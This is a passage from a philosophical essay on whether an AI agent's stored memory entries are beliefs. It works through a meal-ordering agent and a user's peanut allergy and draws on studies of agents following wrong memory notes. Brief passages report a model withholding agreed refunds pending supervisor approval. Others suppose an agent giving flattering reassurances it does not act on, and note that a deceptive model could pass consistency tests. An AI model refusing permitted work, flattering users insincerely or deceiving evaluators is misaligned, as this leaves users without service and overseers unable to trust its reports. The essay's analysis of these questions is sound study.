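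In other experiments, agents usually followed the stored text even though it was wrong. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave web-browsing agents plausible but wrong advice about the task in front of them. The advice mentioned real buttons and menus on the site, and it stayed in the context throughout. Five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, followed it at the first step in 63 to 72 per cent of cases. When Qwen3.5-27B followed it, the model's success rate was 24 per cent, compared with 49 per cent on the same tasks without the advice. A weaker model fell only from 23 to 21 per cent, since it already failed most of the tasks without the advice. Advice meant for a different task on the same website changed success rates by no more than three points, so the content of the advice caused the damage, not the extra text. The effect on ordinary tasks is probably smaller, because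 Chen and colleagues had selected 77 tasks on which memory had already changed the results of at least one model.

In an even plainer case from the island experiment, one agent had written in its notes that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them, and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and agents with blank notes had no trouble building tall towers. When Cloos and colleagues erased the claim, the agent built significantly taller towers, so the note had been keeping it from using an ability the model already had.

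These experiments don't establish a general rule about which side wins, because they use different kinds of text and tasks, and none tests a single entry against a single well-known fact with everything else held constant. A developer could run a simple version of that test on the meal agent by saving the claim about Lotus's satay sauce, removing everything else about the restaurant's ingredients, and seeing whether the agent starts to order satay for Dana.

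Training can also affect how far a model relies on its memory. In Mishra and Mishra's refund tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75 per cent of the time with full transcripts, though weaker models had scored perfectly with them. It quoted the agreed amounts correctly but declined to pay them. It explained that the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said, and it asked for a supervisor's approval. Mishra and Mishra think that safety training may explain this behaviour, though they saw it in only one small set of tasks. They also think it is arguably right for a real customer-service agent. Similarly, if the meal agent had an entry saying that Dana has outgrown her allergy, based only on a message from Tom, it would do well to keep leaving out the peanuts until it had checked with Dana.

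## Is a stored claim a belief if the agent never uses it?

Suppose "Dana is allergic to peanuts" has been in the meal agent's store for a year and has never affected the agent's actions. Perhaps nobody has ordered food for Dana. Perhaps colleagues order for her every week, and the program's search misses the entry each time. Perhaps the program retrieves the entry, but the model writes the same order it would have written without it. Or perhaps, since an upgrade, the program reads only a new folder, and the entry is still in the old one.

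The table shows how a crude and a standard version of representationalism classify these cases, and how dispositionalism does.

| Why the entry has had no effect | Crude representationalism (storage is enough) | Standard representationalism (the sentence must be ready for use) | Dispositionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ordered for Dana | Belief | Belief, if the program would find the entry when somebody did | Belief, if the agent would avoid peanuts when somebody did |
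| The search keeps missing it | Belief | Depends on what "ready" means | No belief, or an in-between case if other requests bring the entry up |
| The model keeps ignoring it | Belief | No belief, unless there was nothing for the entry to change | No belief, with the same exception |
| The program no longer reads the file | Belief | No belief | No belief, unless the agent has the information from elsewhere |

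The crude view is hardest to accept when the program no longer reads the agent's old folder. The agent can't use that folder, just as it can't use a file on a stranger's laptop. If the agent still believes what the folder contains because a developer could reconnect it, then the agent also still believes entries that have been deleted, since developers can restore those too.

Few representationalists would call a stored claim a belief if the program could never retrieve it. The serious disagreement is about a claim that the search keeps missing, because the program could still retrieve it.

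### Knowledge that lies idle

People know many things they never use. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an American who stays at home believes there is at least one church in Nice. In another, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then mentions it while watching a video about molluscs. We would naturally say that Kai believed it the whole time.

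Both theories can count an idle entry as a belief, since neither requires a belief to have had any effects yet. But it still matters what would happen if an occasion to use the entry arose. Suppose two agents have identical files and neither has ever received an order for Dana, but only one has a search that would find the entry about her peanut allergy. For a dispositionalist, only that agent believes she is allergic, although nothing either agent has done so far shows the difference. A developer could find out by copying each agent and giving the copy a test order, which nobody can do with Kai.

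Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, argues that if representationalism is true, people have no idle beliefs. The usual reason for thinking they do is simplicity. You believed your phone was in your pocket when you put it there and when you took it out an hour later, so it seems simplest to suppose that the belief lasted the hour. Frise compares this to seeing the refrigerator light on whenever you open the door and assuming that it stays on when the door is shut.

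His argument draws on psychological research. Human memory mostly keeps fragments and the gist of what we learn, and we rebuild the rest when we recall it. The result depends partly on the wording of the question and on what we have been thinking about lately. So there is usually no lasting representation that matches the supposed belief. We also don't automatically accept what we recall. We first judge, mostly without noticing, whether it came from experience or imagination, using clues such as how detailed it is.

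The point about rebuilding doesn't apply to a text store, because a program can return "Dana is allergic to peanuts" word for word after a year if no background process has rewritten it. Acceptance is still an issue, since the model may treat a retrieved sentence as established, out of date or unsupported, depending on what else is in the context. Claude Opus 4.8 did something like this when it quoted the agreed refunds correctly but declined to pay them. So even an entry preserved word for word is at most something the agent would accept under suitable conditions. Dispositionalists can agree with this, because they take an idle belief to be only a fact about what the believer would do.

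### When the search misses the entry

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) describes a man named Jack who seldom sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans, mutters that he knows this, and can't come up with the name. A printed phone book has a similar limitation. You can look up a person's number in seconds, but to find out whose number you have, you must read through the book page by page.

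If a belief is something Jack can use whenever it is relevant, then saying he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H implies that he can answer both questions, and saying he doesn't implies that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore give up on a single answer and list the information Jack can use in each kind of situation, which they call an access table.

The meal agent's access table might pair the question "Does Dana have any allergies?" with the peanut entry, because the two are similar in meaning, but pair a request for a Thai lunch only with the note about the green curry. A developer learns more from this than from a plain yes or no. "Ready for use" is also too vague, because the peanut entry is ready for the question but not for the lunch request.

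Jack at least realises that he can't recall something, so he can keep trying or look at the mailboxes. When the program misses an entry, nothing in the agent's context indicates that anything is missing, so the agent orders the pad thai as if there were no allergy.

A search can also start to miss an entry because of changes elsewhere in the store. Suppose Dana praises ten curries and the program saves a note about each. These notes may outrank the peanut entry whenever someone orders Thai food. A dispositionalist would have to say that the agent lost some or all of its belief about her allergy because it learned about her taste in curry. This sounds odd, but something similar happens to people. Frise cites research in which recalling some information made people less likely to recall related information.

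### A memory that fades

*Dispositionalism, Yay!*, Ludwig's lecture slides on Schwitzgebel's chapter, summarises an example about forgetting. A student learns that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in passage 6A1 of the *Mengzi*. Over several decades, she gradually forgets the name, what the passage says and where it is, and fewer and fewer things remind her of it. Eventually she mostly can't recall it.

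A representationalist can say that the student still has the belief and that it has only become harder to reach. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, explains this reply using the distinction between competence and performance. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the language. Similarly, if the student fails to retrieve the representation when it is relevant, she has failed in performance but is still competent, as long as she could in principle retrieve it in some circumstances.

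Schwitzgebel objects that unless people never lose any representations, this one must disappear at some moment, and it is hard to say when. He also thinks that if the student sincerely says she doesn't know, and typically can't recall the passage, it is implausible to insist that she still believes it because some trace survives.

An agent's memory can fade in much the same way while every word of the entry survives. Take Smallville's scoring, and suppose for simplicity that an entry needs a total of 1.5 to get into the context. The peanut entry gets 0.4 for importance and 0.6 for relevance to a Thai lunch, so it needs at least 0.5 for recency. Recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 an hour, falls to 0.5 nearly six days after the last retrieval, and from then on lunch orders no longer bring the entry up. A direct question about Dana's allergies is a better match and might get 1.0 for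 relevance, so the entry then needs only 0.1 for recency:

0.995^459 ≈ 0.1

A direct question about Dana's allergies can therefore retrieve the entry for about 19 days. If somebody asks on day ten, the entry's recency returns to the maximum, and lunch orders retrieve it again for nearly six days. If nobody asks in that time, the agent will answer any later question by saying that it has no allergy on file for Dana.

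Schwitzgebel's first objection doesn't apply here, because the representation hasn't disappeared. His other objection is as strong as before. On day 30, the agent orders Dana dishes with peanuts and, if she asks, tells her it knows of no allergy. Someone who opened the file could fairly say that the agent has the information, but saying that it believes she is allergic would mislead anyone who wanted to know what it will order.

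The competence reply works for the tired speaker because she usually speaks well, so we can treat her stumble as a departure from her normal performance. By day 30, the agent normally misses the entry, so we can't treat a miss the same way.

Human forgetting is also more gradual than this. Schwitzgebel once knew the surname of his college roommate's best friend. When he could no longer recall it easily, he could still have picked it out from similar names for some time, though less and less reliably. The Smallville entry stops affecting each kind of request at a definite hour. Still, between days 6 and 19, the agent can answer questions about the allergy but doesn't take it into account when it orders, which fits Schwitzgebel's description of an in-between belief.

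### What if someone put the entry in front of the model?

A representationalist can also defend the unused entry by arguing that if the program did retrieve "Dana is allergic to peanuts", the agent would avoid peanuts. On this view, the entry is ready to guide action and only needs to be retrieved.

But almost any clear text would guide the agent if it were in the context. For example, a web page might list sesame as an ingredient in the noodles at a restaurant in Lima. If someone pasted the page into the context, an agent that had never visited it could use it to choose a lunch without sesame, but the agent doesn't already believe that the noodles contain sesame.

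An example from Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* helps to explain where the defence goes wrong. Lewis and a certain disc are disposed such that, if they came together, the disc would cause him to have a sensation of yellow. We can attribute this disposition to the disc, to Lewis, or to the pair. The peanut entry and the model form a similar pair, but so do the Lima page and the model. The defence mostly describes the model's general ability to use what it reads.

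Frise discusses a human version of the problem, taken from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A train passenger has woken from a nap but hasn't yet opened his eyes. If he opened them, he would immediately form beliefs about the landscape outside, but he doesn't have those beliefs yet. Dispositionalists need to exclude this case too, and according to Frise, they do so by leaving out dispositions that involve getting new information through the senses.

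That limit is hard to apply to an agent because the agent may read its memory the same way it reads everything else. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model requests a saved file much as it would request a restaurant's menu. To count the menu, but not the saved file, as new information, we have to decide which files belong to the agent, much as we would for a person who relies on a notebook.

Frise adds a condition about familiarity. He suggests that we can loosely credit someone with a stored belief that P if they are disposed to believe P, are disposed to believe that they believed it before, and aren't disposed to think that their most recent attitude to it was anything else. The passenger doesn't meet this condition because he wouldn't think that he had already believed in the particular barn he sees. In an agent, familiarity may depend mainly on labels. If a developer pasted the Lima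 page under the heading "Your memories", the model might well describe the page's contents as things it had known for some time.

A more promising limit counts only what the agent's own memory search would retrieve during its ordinary work. This includes an idle entry that the search would find, but excludes the Lima page, the abandoned folder, and any entry that would reach the context only if a developer copied it there by hand.

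The requests also have to be ordinary. "Read me line 240 of your notes" might produce the peanut entry, but the person asking would already have found it. "Is Dana allergic to peanuts?" is also an unusually easy query. Such questions would be a fair test of an agent in a clinic, where a receptionist might ask them all day. The meal agent mainly orders food, so we should look first at what its search finds when someone asks for lunch.

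Even then, a search that finds the entry once in 50 orders isn't good enough, so the defence needs some level of reliability. The obvious measure is an average over all the relevant requests:

reliability = sum, over all kinds of request, of (share of requests of that kind × retrieval rate for that kind)

Suppose 90 per cent of the requests that concern Dana's diet are lunch orders and 10 per cent are direct questions. The search finds the entry for 20 per cent of the orders and all of the questions, so the agent's reliability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 28 per cent. If a manager starts asking about Dana's allergies, until there are as many direct questions as orders, the figure rises to 60 per cent. If the required level were 50 per cent, the agent would have acquired a belief because the manager asked more questions, although it handles each kind of request exactly as before.

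We can avoid this by setting a level for each kind of request, which amounts to filling in an access table with rates. Elga and Rayo suggest making the kinds narrow enough to account for as much of the agent's behaviour as possible, but broad enough to give a systematic description rather than a list of incidents. "Lunch orders" and "questions about diet" seem about right, but "Thai lunches ordered on a rainy Tuesday" is too narrow.

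With these limits, the defence excludes the page from Lima, but it also changes what the representationalist is defending. The sentence is either in the store or not, while retrieval rates come in degrees and differ between tasks. If belief requires both the sentence and good enough rates, a belief can weaken even though its representation doesn't. In a related argument about people, Frise says that if merely having the potential to represent something counts as representing it, representationalism is no longer relevantly different from dispositionalism.

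### Blocked and absent dispositions

Sometimes an agent doesn't act on an entry because something prevents it. Suppose the office has to order the same set lunch for everyone, and it contains peanuts. The agent can't order Dana anything else, but it writes to the organiser about her allergy and asks for an exception. The agent is still disposed to avoid ordering her peanuts, but the rule about set lunches prevents it from doing so.

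The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses such cases in connection with a simple analysis:

An object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C obtained.

A fragile glass wrapped in packing material is a standard counterexample. It wouldn't break if someone struck it, but most people would say it is still disposed to break when struck and that the packing only keeps it from breaking. Philosophers call the packing a mask.

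The analysis can also attribute a disposition to something that lacks it. Suppose we connect a dead electrical wire to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if touched, but until then it is dead and has no disposition to conduct. Philosophers call this kind of device a fink.

A memory search resembles a fink, such as a device that makes a dead wire live only when a conductor touches it. The model alone is like the dead wire, because it has no disposition to keep peanuts out of Dana's lunch until an order for her arrives and the search supplies the entry about her allergy. But the search is part of the whole agent, so the agent had the disposition all along. This is a further reason to apply dispositionalism to the whole system. It also explains why the agent doesn't already have the belief if a colleague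 who isn't part of it watches for Dana's orders and pastes in her allergy each time.

A fink can also work in reverse, by making a live wire go dead whenever something is about to touch it. Suppose the peanut entry sits in the agent's context all morning. At noon, somebody sends an order with a very long menu, and the program makes room for the menu by dropping the entry. David Lewis proposed an analysis meant for cases like this. Slightly simplified, it reads:

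An object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if C held and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. If B is the property of having the entry in context, the agent was disposed all morning to avoid peanuts, because it would have avoided them if the entry had stayed in context. That may be right if long menus are rare. If every order comes with a long menu, the disposition never affects Dana's lunch, and we should be reluctant to call it a belief without qualification.

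The entry that the search keeps missing, by contrast, stays in the store throughout the order but has no effect, so its presence doesn't give the agent the disposition that Lewis describes. A representationalist might answer that the search formula masks the disposition, as packing material masks a glass's fragility. But changing the search formula changes how the agent works, whereas unwrapping a glass doesn't change the glass. Philosophers disagree about whether part of a thing can mask that thing's own dispositions, but here it seems better to say that the agent lacks the disposition than that it has one which its own search permanently blocks.

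Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen also reject the usual description of the glass. According to the encyclopedia, they hold that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not disposed to break when struck. If we follow them, the meal agent is disposed to avoid peanuts when it orders for Dana with the entry in its context, but not disposed to avoid them when it orders for her. Everyone can agree on that description, but Dana wants to know what the agent will do when it orders for her with the search it actually has.

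Whether an obstacle is temporary also matters. If the connection to the memory store fails for an hour, the agent is like a person under anaesthetic, who keeps her beliefs while unconscious. Once the connection returns, the agent avoids peanuts again without being retaught. If nobody intends to reconnect the old folder, the agent has lost the disposition. If the connection has been down for two months and a repair is promised but not scheduled, one could reasonably say either that the agent still has the disposition or that it has lost it.

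### Entries that reach the context and change nothing

If the program retrieves an entry and the order stays the same, the agent has not necessarily ignored the entry. The restaurant may serve nothing with peanuts, or the colleague placing the order may already have written "no peanuts for Dana". The entry might have changed the order if the menu or the message had been different, and that is enough for it to count as a belief under both theories.

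People also set beliefs aside for good reasons. Whittle (2012), in *Belief, Information and Reasoning*, describes Rachel, who wants to go on safari next summer, checks her bank balance and concludes that she will stay in the United States. Later, in a deli, she buys a lottery ticket, thinking that if she wins she will go on safari. She can't be relying on her earlier conclusion, because it implies that the ticket will lose. Yet when a friend calls that evening to ask whether she will be around next summer, she says yes without working it out again.

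Whittle concludes that no single state can be both our way of storing information and what we are always willing to use in reasoning. He proposes two kinds of belief, one that depends only on the information we have and another that also depends on which possibilities we are taking seriously. An agent might have similar reasons to set an entry aside. If its notes record that Tom has no allergies, it may rely on them when planning an ordinary lunch but ask him to confirm when drawing up an emergency plan, where the possibility of a mistake matters more.

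These explanations don't cover an agent that has the peanut entry in its context for every order, chooses dishes with peanuts about as often as it would without the entry, and doesn't mention the allergy when it would be relevant. We can't say that the entry would guide the agent if the program retrieved it, because the program already does. The entry is a belief only on the crude view. Even Mandelbaum, who thinks that people automatically believe what they hear, doesn't appeal to storage alone. According to Schwitzgebel, Mandelbaum says that someone who rejects "dogs are made of paper" still believes it because the representation gets stored and starts to influence their thinking. That reason doesn't apply to the peanut entry, which is stored but has no such influence.

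## What does an agent believe when its conduct contradicts its memory?

An agent that never uses its entry about Dana's allergy is at least consistent. It is harder to say what an agent believes when it uses the entry for some purposes and acts against it for others. Suppose the meal agent tells Dana that it knows about her peanut allergy and will be careful, then orders her chicken satay ten minutes later with the entry still in its context.

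An agent can contradict its memory in other ways. The store might contain both "Dana is allergic to peanuts" and "Dana has no food allergies", so that almost anything the agent does for her goes against one of them. Or the agent might read that Lotus puts ground peanuts in its fried rice, which few restaurants do, and still order it for Dana, as it would have if it had relied only on its training.

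### Other explanations for the satay

The satay order conflicts with the allergy entry only if the agent knew that satay contains peanuts, wanted Dana to be safe, was free to order something else and meant to order the satay.

The simplest explanation is that the agent didn't know the dish contained peanuts. Current models will usually say that satay sauce contains peanuts if asked, but the menu may list the dish only as "grilled chicken skewers". If the agent picks something else once the menu names the sauce, it was missing a fact about the food, not about Dana. If the menu already named the sauce, and the agent can say what is in it when asked separately, then it had the facts about both the food and Dana but failed to combine them.

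The agent may also have put something else before Dana's safety, such as a rule to keep lunches under $15 when only the satay was that cheap. That would be alarming, but the agent could still believe that she is allergic, just as a driver who speeds to catch a train may believe that the road is icy. The developer can raise the budget and see whether the agent stops ordering satay.

An instruction can have the same effect. Someone may have told the agent to order exactly what people ask for, and Dana may have asked for satay because her brother was joining her for lunch. In that case, a better sign of what the agent believes is whether it mentions the peanuts before placing the order.

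The agent may instead have made a slip, such as planning to order basil chicken, number 41 on the menu, but sending 14, the number for satay. A developer can check by reading the plan and repeating the same request a hundred times. The satay orders would look like slips if there were only two of them, but not if there were sixty.

The reassurance also needs checking, because a model that tends to write whatever pleases the user might have promised Dana to be careful without regard to its memory. The order would then contradict a promise that was polite but not sincere.

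The conflict can always be explained away. Wilder, a machine-learning researcher who studies whether language models have beliefs, points out that one can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. If the agent orders satay for Dana only on Tuesdays, perhaps it thinks her allergy goes away on Tuesdays. No single order rules this out, since conduct depends on both belief and desire. Wilder proposes comparing the agent with a rational one that has the same information, which would have no reason to think the allergy goes away on Tuesdays.

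Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, sets a similar limit on excuses for people who don't act as they say they believe. Roughly, we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make it pointless to attribute the belief. The budget excuse passes this test because we can use it to predict that the agent will buy cheap food for other people too. If no such explanation works, and the agent keeps reassuring Dana and ordering her satay, its words and conduct really conflict.

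### The sincere egalitarian

Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of conflict in people. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and well, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of class, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student than from a white one. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is capable. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it. She isn't lying, and she has no hidden goal that would explain her surprise.

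A representationalist can say that Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they aren't. On this view, her mind contains two representations with contradictory contents, and which one she draws on depends on the situation. She draws on the egalitarian one in a debate and on the other when she faces a room full of new students.

Dispositionalists tend to reject this answer. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* compares having two contradictory beliefs to being an extravert and an introvert at once. Nobody can closely match both profiles, because each includes dispositions that the other excludes. Juliet has part of the profile for believing in equality and part of the profile for the opposite belief, so a dispositionalist calls hers an in-between belief.

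We can still sometimes give a simple answer, depending on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. Its owner can call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, and unstable if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, we can say that Juliet believes in equality if we only want to know which side she will take in a debate, but it is fairer to say that she doesn't if one black student is advising another about whether to take her class. If a colleague wants the meal agent to fill in a form about Dana's diet, it may be good enough to say that the agent knows about her allergy. But Dana needs to be told that it doesn't know if she is deciding whether to check her lunch before she eats it.

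An in-between belief also differs from uncertainty. An agent that thought Dana had a 50 per cent chance of being allergic would hedge when she asked, but would still avoid peanuts when it ordered, since a mistake could be dangerous. No single level of confidence explains why the agent in the satay case answers emphatically but orders carelessly.

Some philosophers attribute just one of the two beliefs to Juliet. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think that belief depends on a person's considered judgement, so Juliet believes in equality. David Hunter thinks that it depends on how she treats the world, so she believes in inequality and is alienated from that belief. Schwitzgebel rejects both answers because each leaves out half of what we care about. But he says that if he had to choose, he would attribute the racist belief to her, because it better fits the everyday behaviour that her students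 and co-workers have to deal with. By the same reasoning, the satay should count for more than the reassurance when we decide what the agent believes.

### Can representationalists allow for in-between cases?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this argument takes the metaphor of the belief box too literally, since the metaphor implies nothing about how the mind stores beliefs. They explain Juliet's case the same way they explain Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street. Her speech and conscious planning draw on an egalitarian belief stored in one fragment of her mind, while her quick reactions draw on a racist belief stored in another.

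They add that access to a stored belief comes in degrees. It varies in how many parts of the mind can use the belief, how much effort this takes, how many conditions it works in, and how much the belief affects behaviour. When we can't say whether a person in a story believes something, the story may have left out which kind of access has failed, and experiments could find that out.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also claim to explain more than dispositionalists can. In one example, a mother insists that her teenage son doesn't smoke marijuana, but feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. She is also especially harsh about a friend whose child does smoke it. A dispositionalist can describe her harshness, but they think they can explain it. On their account, she believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't. These beliefs clash whenever the subject comes up, and she relieves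 the discomfort by condemning someone else. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that their theory will often conflict with ordinary judgements about what people believe.

Schwitzgebel concedes that the yes-or-no picture of belief is a fault of representationalism's metaphors, not of the view itself, since a representation can play part of a belief's role without playing all of it. He also allows that someone might have two contradictory representations in different subsystems. But he denies that this would give them two contradictory beliefs, because a belief has to be integrated with the rest of the mind. He also argues that nobody understands the claim that Juliet believes both things until we add that she speaks in one way and reacts in another. Once we have added that, he thinks, saying that she has contradictory beliefs only causes confusion.

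That seems right if we only want to predict what Juliet will do, but it is less convincing if we want to change her. Two competing representations might produce the same behaviour today as a single weakly connected one, yet need a different remedy. A dispositionalist can also investigate which of these she has, and treat what they find as an explanation of the in-between belief.

Representationalists hypothesize a second representation to explain Juliet's reactions. With an agent, we can check whether there is one. When the meal agent orders satay, a developer can search its store for an entry that implies Dana can eat peanuts. If there isn't one, nothing else in the context implies it, and the model learned nothing about Dana in training, a representationalist has little reason to attribute a contradictory belief to the agent. More plausibly, the model had one relevant representation and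 failed to use it. If this happens once, both sides can say that the agent believes Dana is allergic and made a mistake. If it happens every week, a dispositionalist will say the agent has an in-between belief, and a representationalist has to decide whether an entry that guides only what the agent says is connected enough to the rest of the system to be a belief.

### When the store contains both sentences

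If the program has saved both "Dana is allergic to peanuts" and "Dana has no food allergies", the conflicting representation is easy to find. On the crude view that storage is enough for belief, the agent has believed both sentences since the program saved the second one. On any better view, we have to know which sentence the program retrieves and what the model does with it to say what the agent believes.

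Suppose the second sentence is part of a longer entry, "Dana has no food allergies and loves Thai food". The agent retrieves the first entry when asked about allergies and the second when ordering lunch. It tells Dana that she is allergic and then, without any sign of doubt, orders her a pad thai. This is close to a literal case of fragmentation. Each entry guides a range of behaviour, much as a belief would, and together they explain where the agent's behaviour splits. "It believes both" is a reasonable summary, and it helps the developer find the entry that needs correcting. A dispositionalist can describe the same split by listing what the agent does in response to each kind of request, but would need to look at the stored entries to explain it.

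Even then, the agent need not believe a contradiction. It can believe P and also believe not-P without believing "P and not-P", which is a separate state. An agent in that state would tell people that Dana both is and isn't allergic. The meal agent never does this, because its search never returns the two entries together.

The answer is different when the program retrieves both entries together. Suppose the peanut entry mentions a letter from Dana's doctor, and the agent always follows that entry. The other entry then has no influence on what the agent orders, and the agent has only one belief about the matter. If the agent instead asks Dana which entry is correct before ordering anything, it has suspended judgement, and neither entry expresses what it believes.

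When a fact had changed, the agents that Mishra and Mishra tested sometimes asked the user and sometimes averaged the old and new values. Suppose one memory entry lists an agreed refund as $40, another lists it as $60, and the agent pays $50, a figure that appears in neither entry. Someone who inferred the agent's beliefs from its files would attribute two beliefs about the refund to it and miss the one that best fits the payment.

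### When training wins

In the fried-rice case, nothing in the memory store conflicts with the entry about Lotus. The conflicting information comes from training, which included many descriptions of fried rice without peanuts. Agents differ in how often such general knowledge overrides what they read. When it overrides a stored entry, it isn't obvious that the agent disbelieves that entry.

Schwitzgebel describes a similar case in a person. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month, and realises at once that he will need another route. Yet on each of the next two days he drives towards the bridge. He also gets his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning, although his new route goes past the shop. Like the agent, Ben has one recent sentence competing with a pattern he learned over a long time. Schwitzgebel concludes that Ben is somewhere between believing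 and not believing that the bridge is closed.

But Ben has presumably lost track of the email by the time he is driving, whereas the agent has the entry in its context when it orders. Gendler (2007) gives a closer parallel in *Alief and Belief*. She had travelled to a meeting without her wallet and had to borrow cash from a friend. While explaining to him that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so that she could put the money in it. She argues that she hadn't forgotten where the wallet was, wasn't unsure, and wasn't deceiving her friend or herself.

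Gendler says that she believed her wallet was at home but had an "alief" that conflicted with that belief. An alief is a bundle of associations, triggered by something in one's surroundings or mind, that links a representation of the situation, a feeling and an impulse to act. Visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it. They also have an alief that links the sight of a drop, fear and an urge to retreat.

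One could similarly say that the agent believes the entry about Lotus but has an alief that links fried rice with lunches free of peanuts. The comparison is imperfect because an alief includes a feeling, which the agent may not have. Some philosophers doubt that we need the category even for people. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Another objection is that ordinary beliefs might have all the properties that supposedly distinguish aliefs.

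Schwitzgebel objects that Gendler separates reason from habit too sharply, since habits can respond to evidence and considered opinions often don't. When he starts parking in a new place, he may immediately start walking there after work without thinking. The line would be even harder to draw in a language model, because the same network produces both the careful answer and the careless order. The nearest equivalent might be the difference between answering immediately and reasoning first. If the agent orders the fried rice only when it answers immediately, calling the order a habit at least helps predict when it will happen.

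Saying that the agent "really" believes whatever it says when asked also carries a practical risk. Schwitzgebel complains that people who equate their attitudes with what they sincerely endorse get too flattering a picture of themselves. A company would flatter its product in the same way if it answered Dana's complaint by insisting that its agent had believed all along that she had an allergy.

Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, suggests instead that a person's confidence can change sharply with the context. On this view, Ben may be almost certain that the bridge is closed while he reads the email and much less certain at the wheel. The view suits an agent whose program builds a new context for each call. Schwitzgebel objects that the view leaves us with nothing to say about a person's general attitude. When Juliet is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, she must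 still have some overall attitude to racial equality. The objection applies even more clearly to an agent, which does nothing between calls, though Dana may still want to know on Monday evening whether the agent has taken in that the fried rice contains peanuts.

### Testing whether decisions fit stated beliefs

Researchers can test whether a model's decisions match its statements without first establishing its preferences. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a given condition. In a separate context, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions of each. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal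 reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

Yamin and colleagues proved that any roughly rational decision-maker whose stated probability is its real belief must meet two conditions. The first is:

Pr(decision, given the stated probability and the patient's true condition) = Pr(decision, given the stated probability)

Suppose a model gives many patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them, and those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its decisions must then reflect information that its stated probabilities left out. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model shifts towards decisions that are better if the patient is ill.

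Neither condition depends on how the model weighs a false alarm against a missed illness. The one restriction on its preferences is that the value of a decision may depend only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, one could explain any set of diagnoses by saying that the model prefers to diagnose patients who fit those descriptions, which is the kind of made-up preference that Wilder, who worked on the study, warns about.

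All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but usually by a small margin. Yamin and colleagues measured the gap by using the model's stated probability to predict who was ill, then checking how much adding the model's decision reduced the error. The error fell by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and by about 5 or 6 per cent for each of the other three models. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

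So the better models' decisions mostly fitted what they said. But a model that met both conditions might still not believe what it reported. As Yamin and colleagues point out, the tests can show that a report is false but can't prove that it is true, and a model good enough at deception could pass them. Each prompt contained all the evidence about the patient, so the results don't show whether an agent acts on facts it has to retrieve from memory.

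A follow-up, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), tested whether a single degree of belief could summarise a model's answers about a case. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden killer in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The prompts asked for probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred one degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

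Some apparent contradictions depended on wording. When the prompt described an action as a bet, weaker models often required a higher probability before acting, even though the stakes were equivalent. This could reflect a difference in belief or caution about betting. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, and sampled several probabilities after each round. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which round the model was continuing from. This lends some support to Rowbottom's view. The meal agent might reassure Dana after one line of reasoning and order the satay after another, without holding two lasting beliefs that conflict.

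### Testing whether the stated reason drove the choice

The meal agent might also be wrong about its reasons, saying that it chose a dish because of Dana's allergy when the price made the difference. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for errors of this kind. They gave models two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most. Other problems concerned public policies and software. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, all fairly small models, in settings with and without extended reasoning.

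To work out what drove the choices, they fitted a formula to each model's decisions on 400 problems per theme:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

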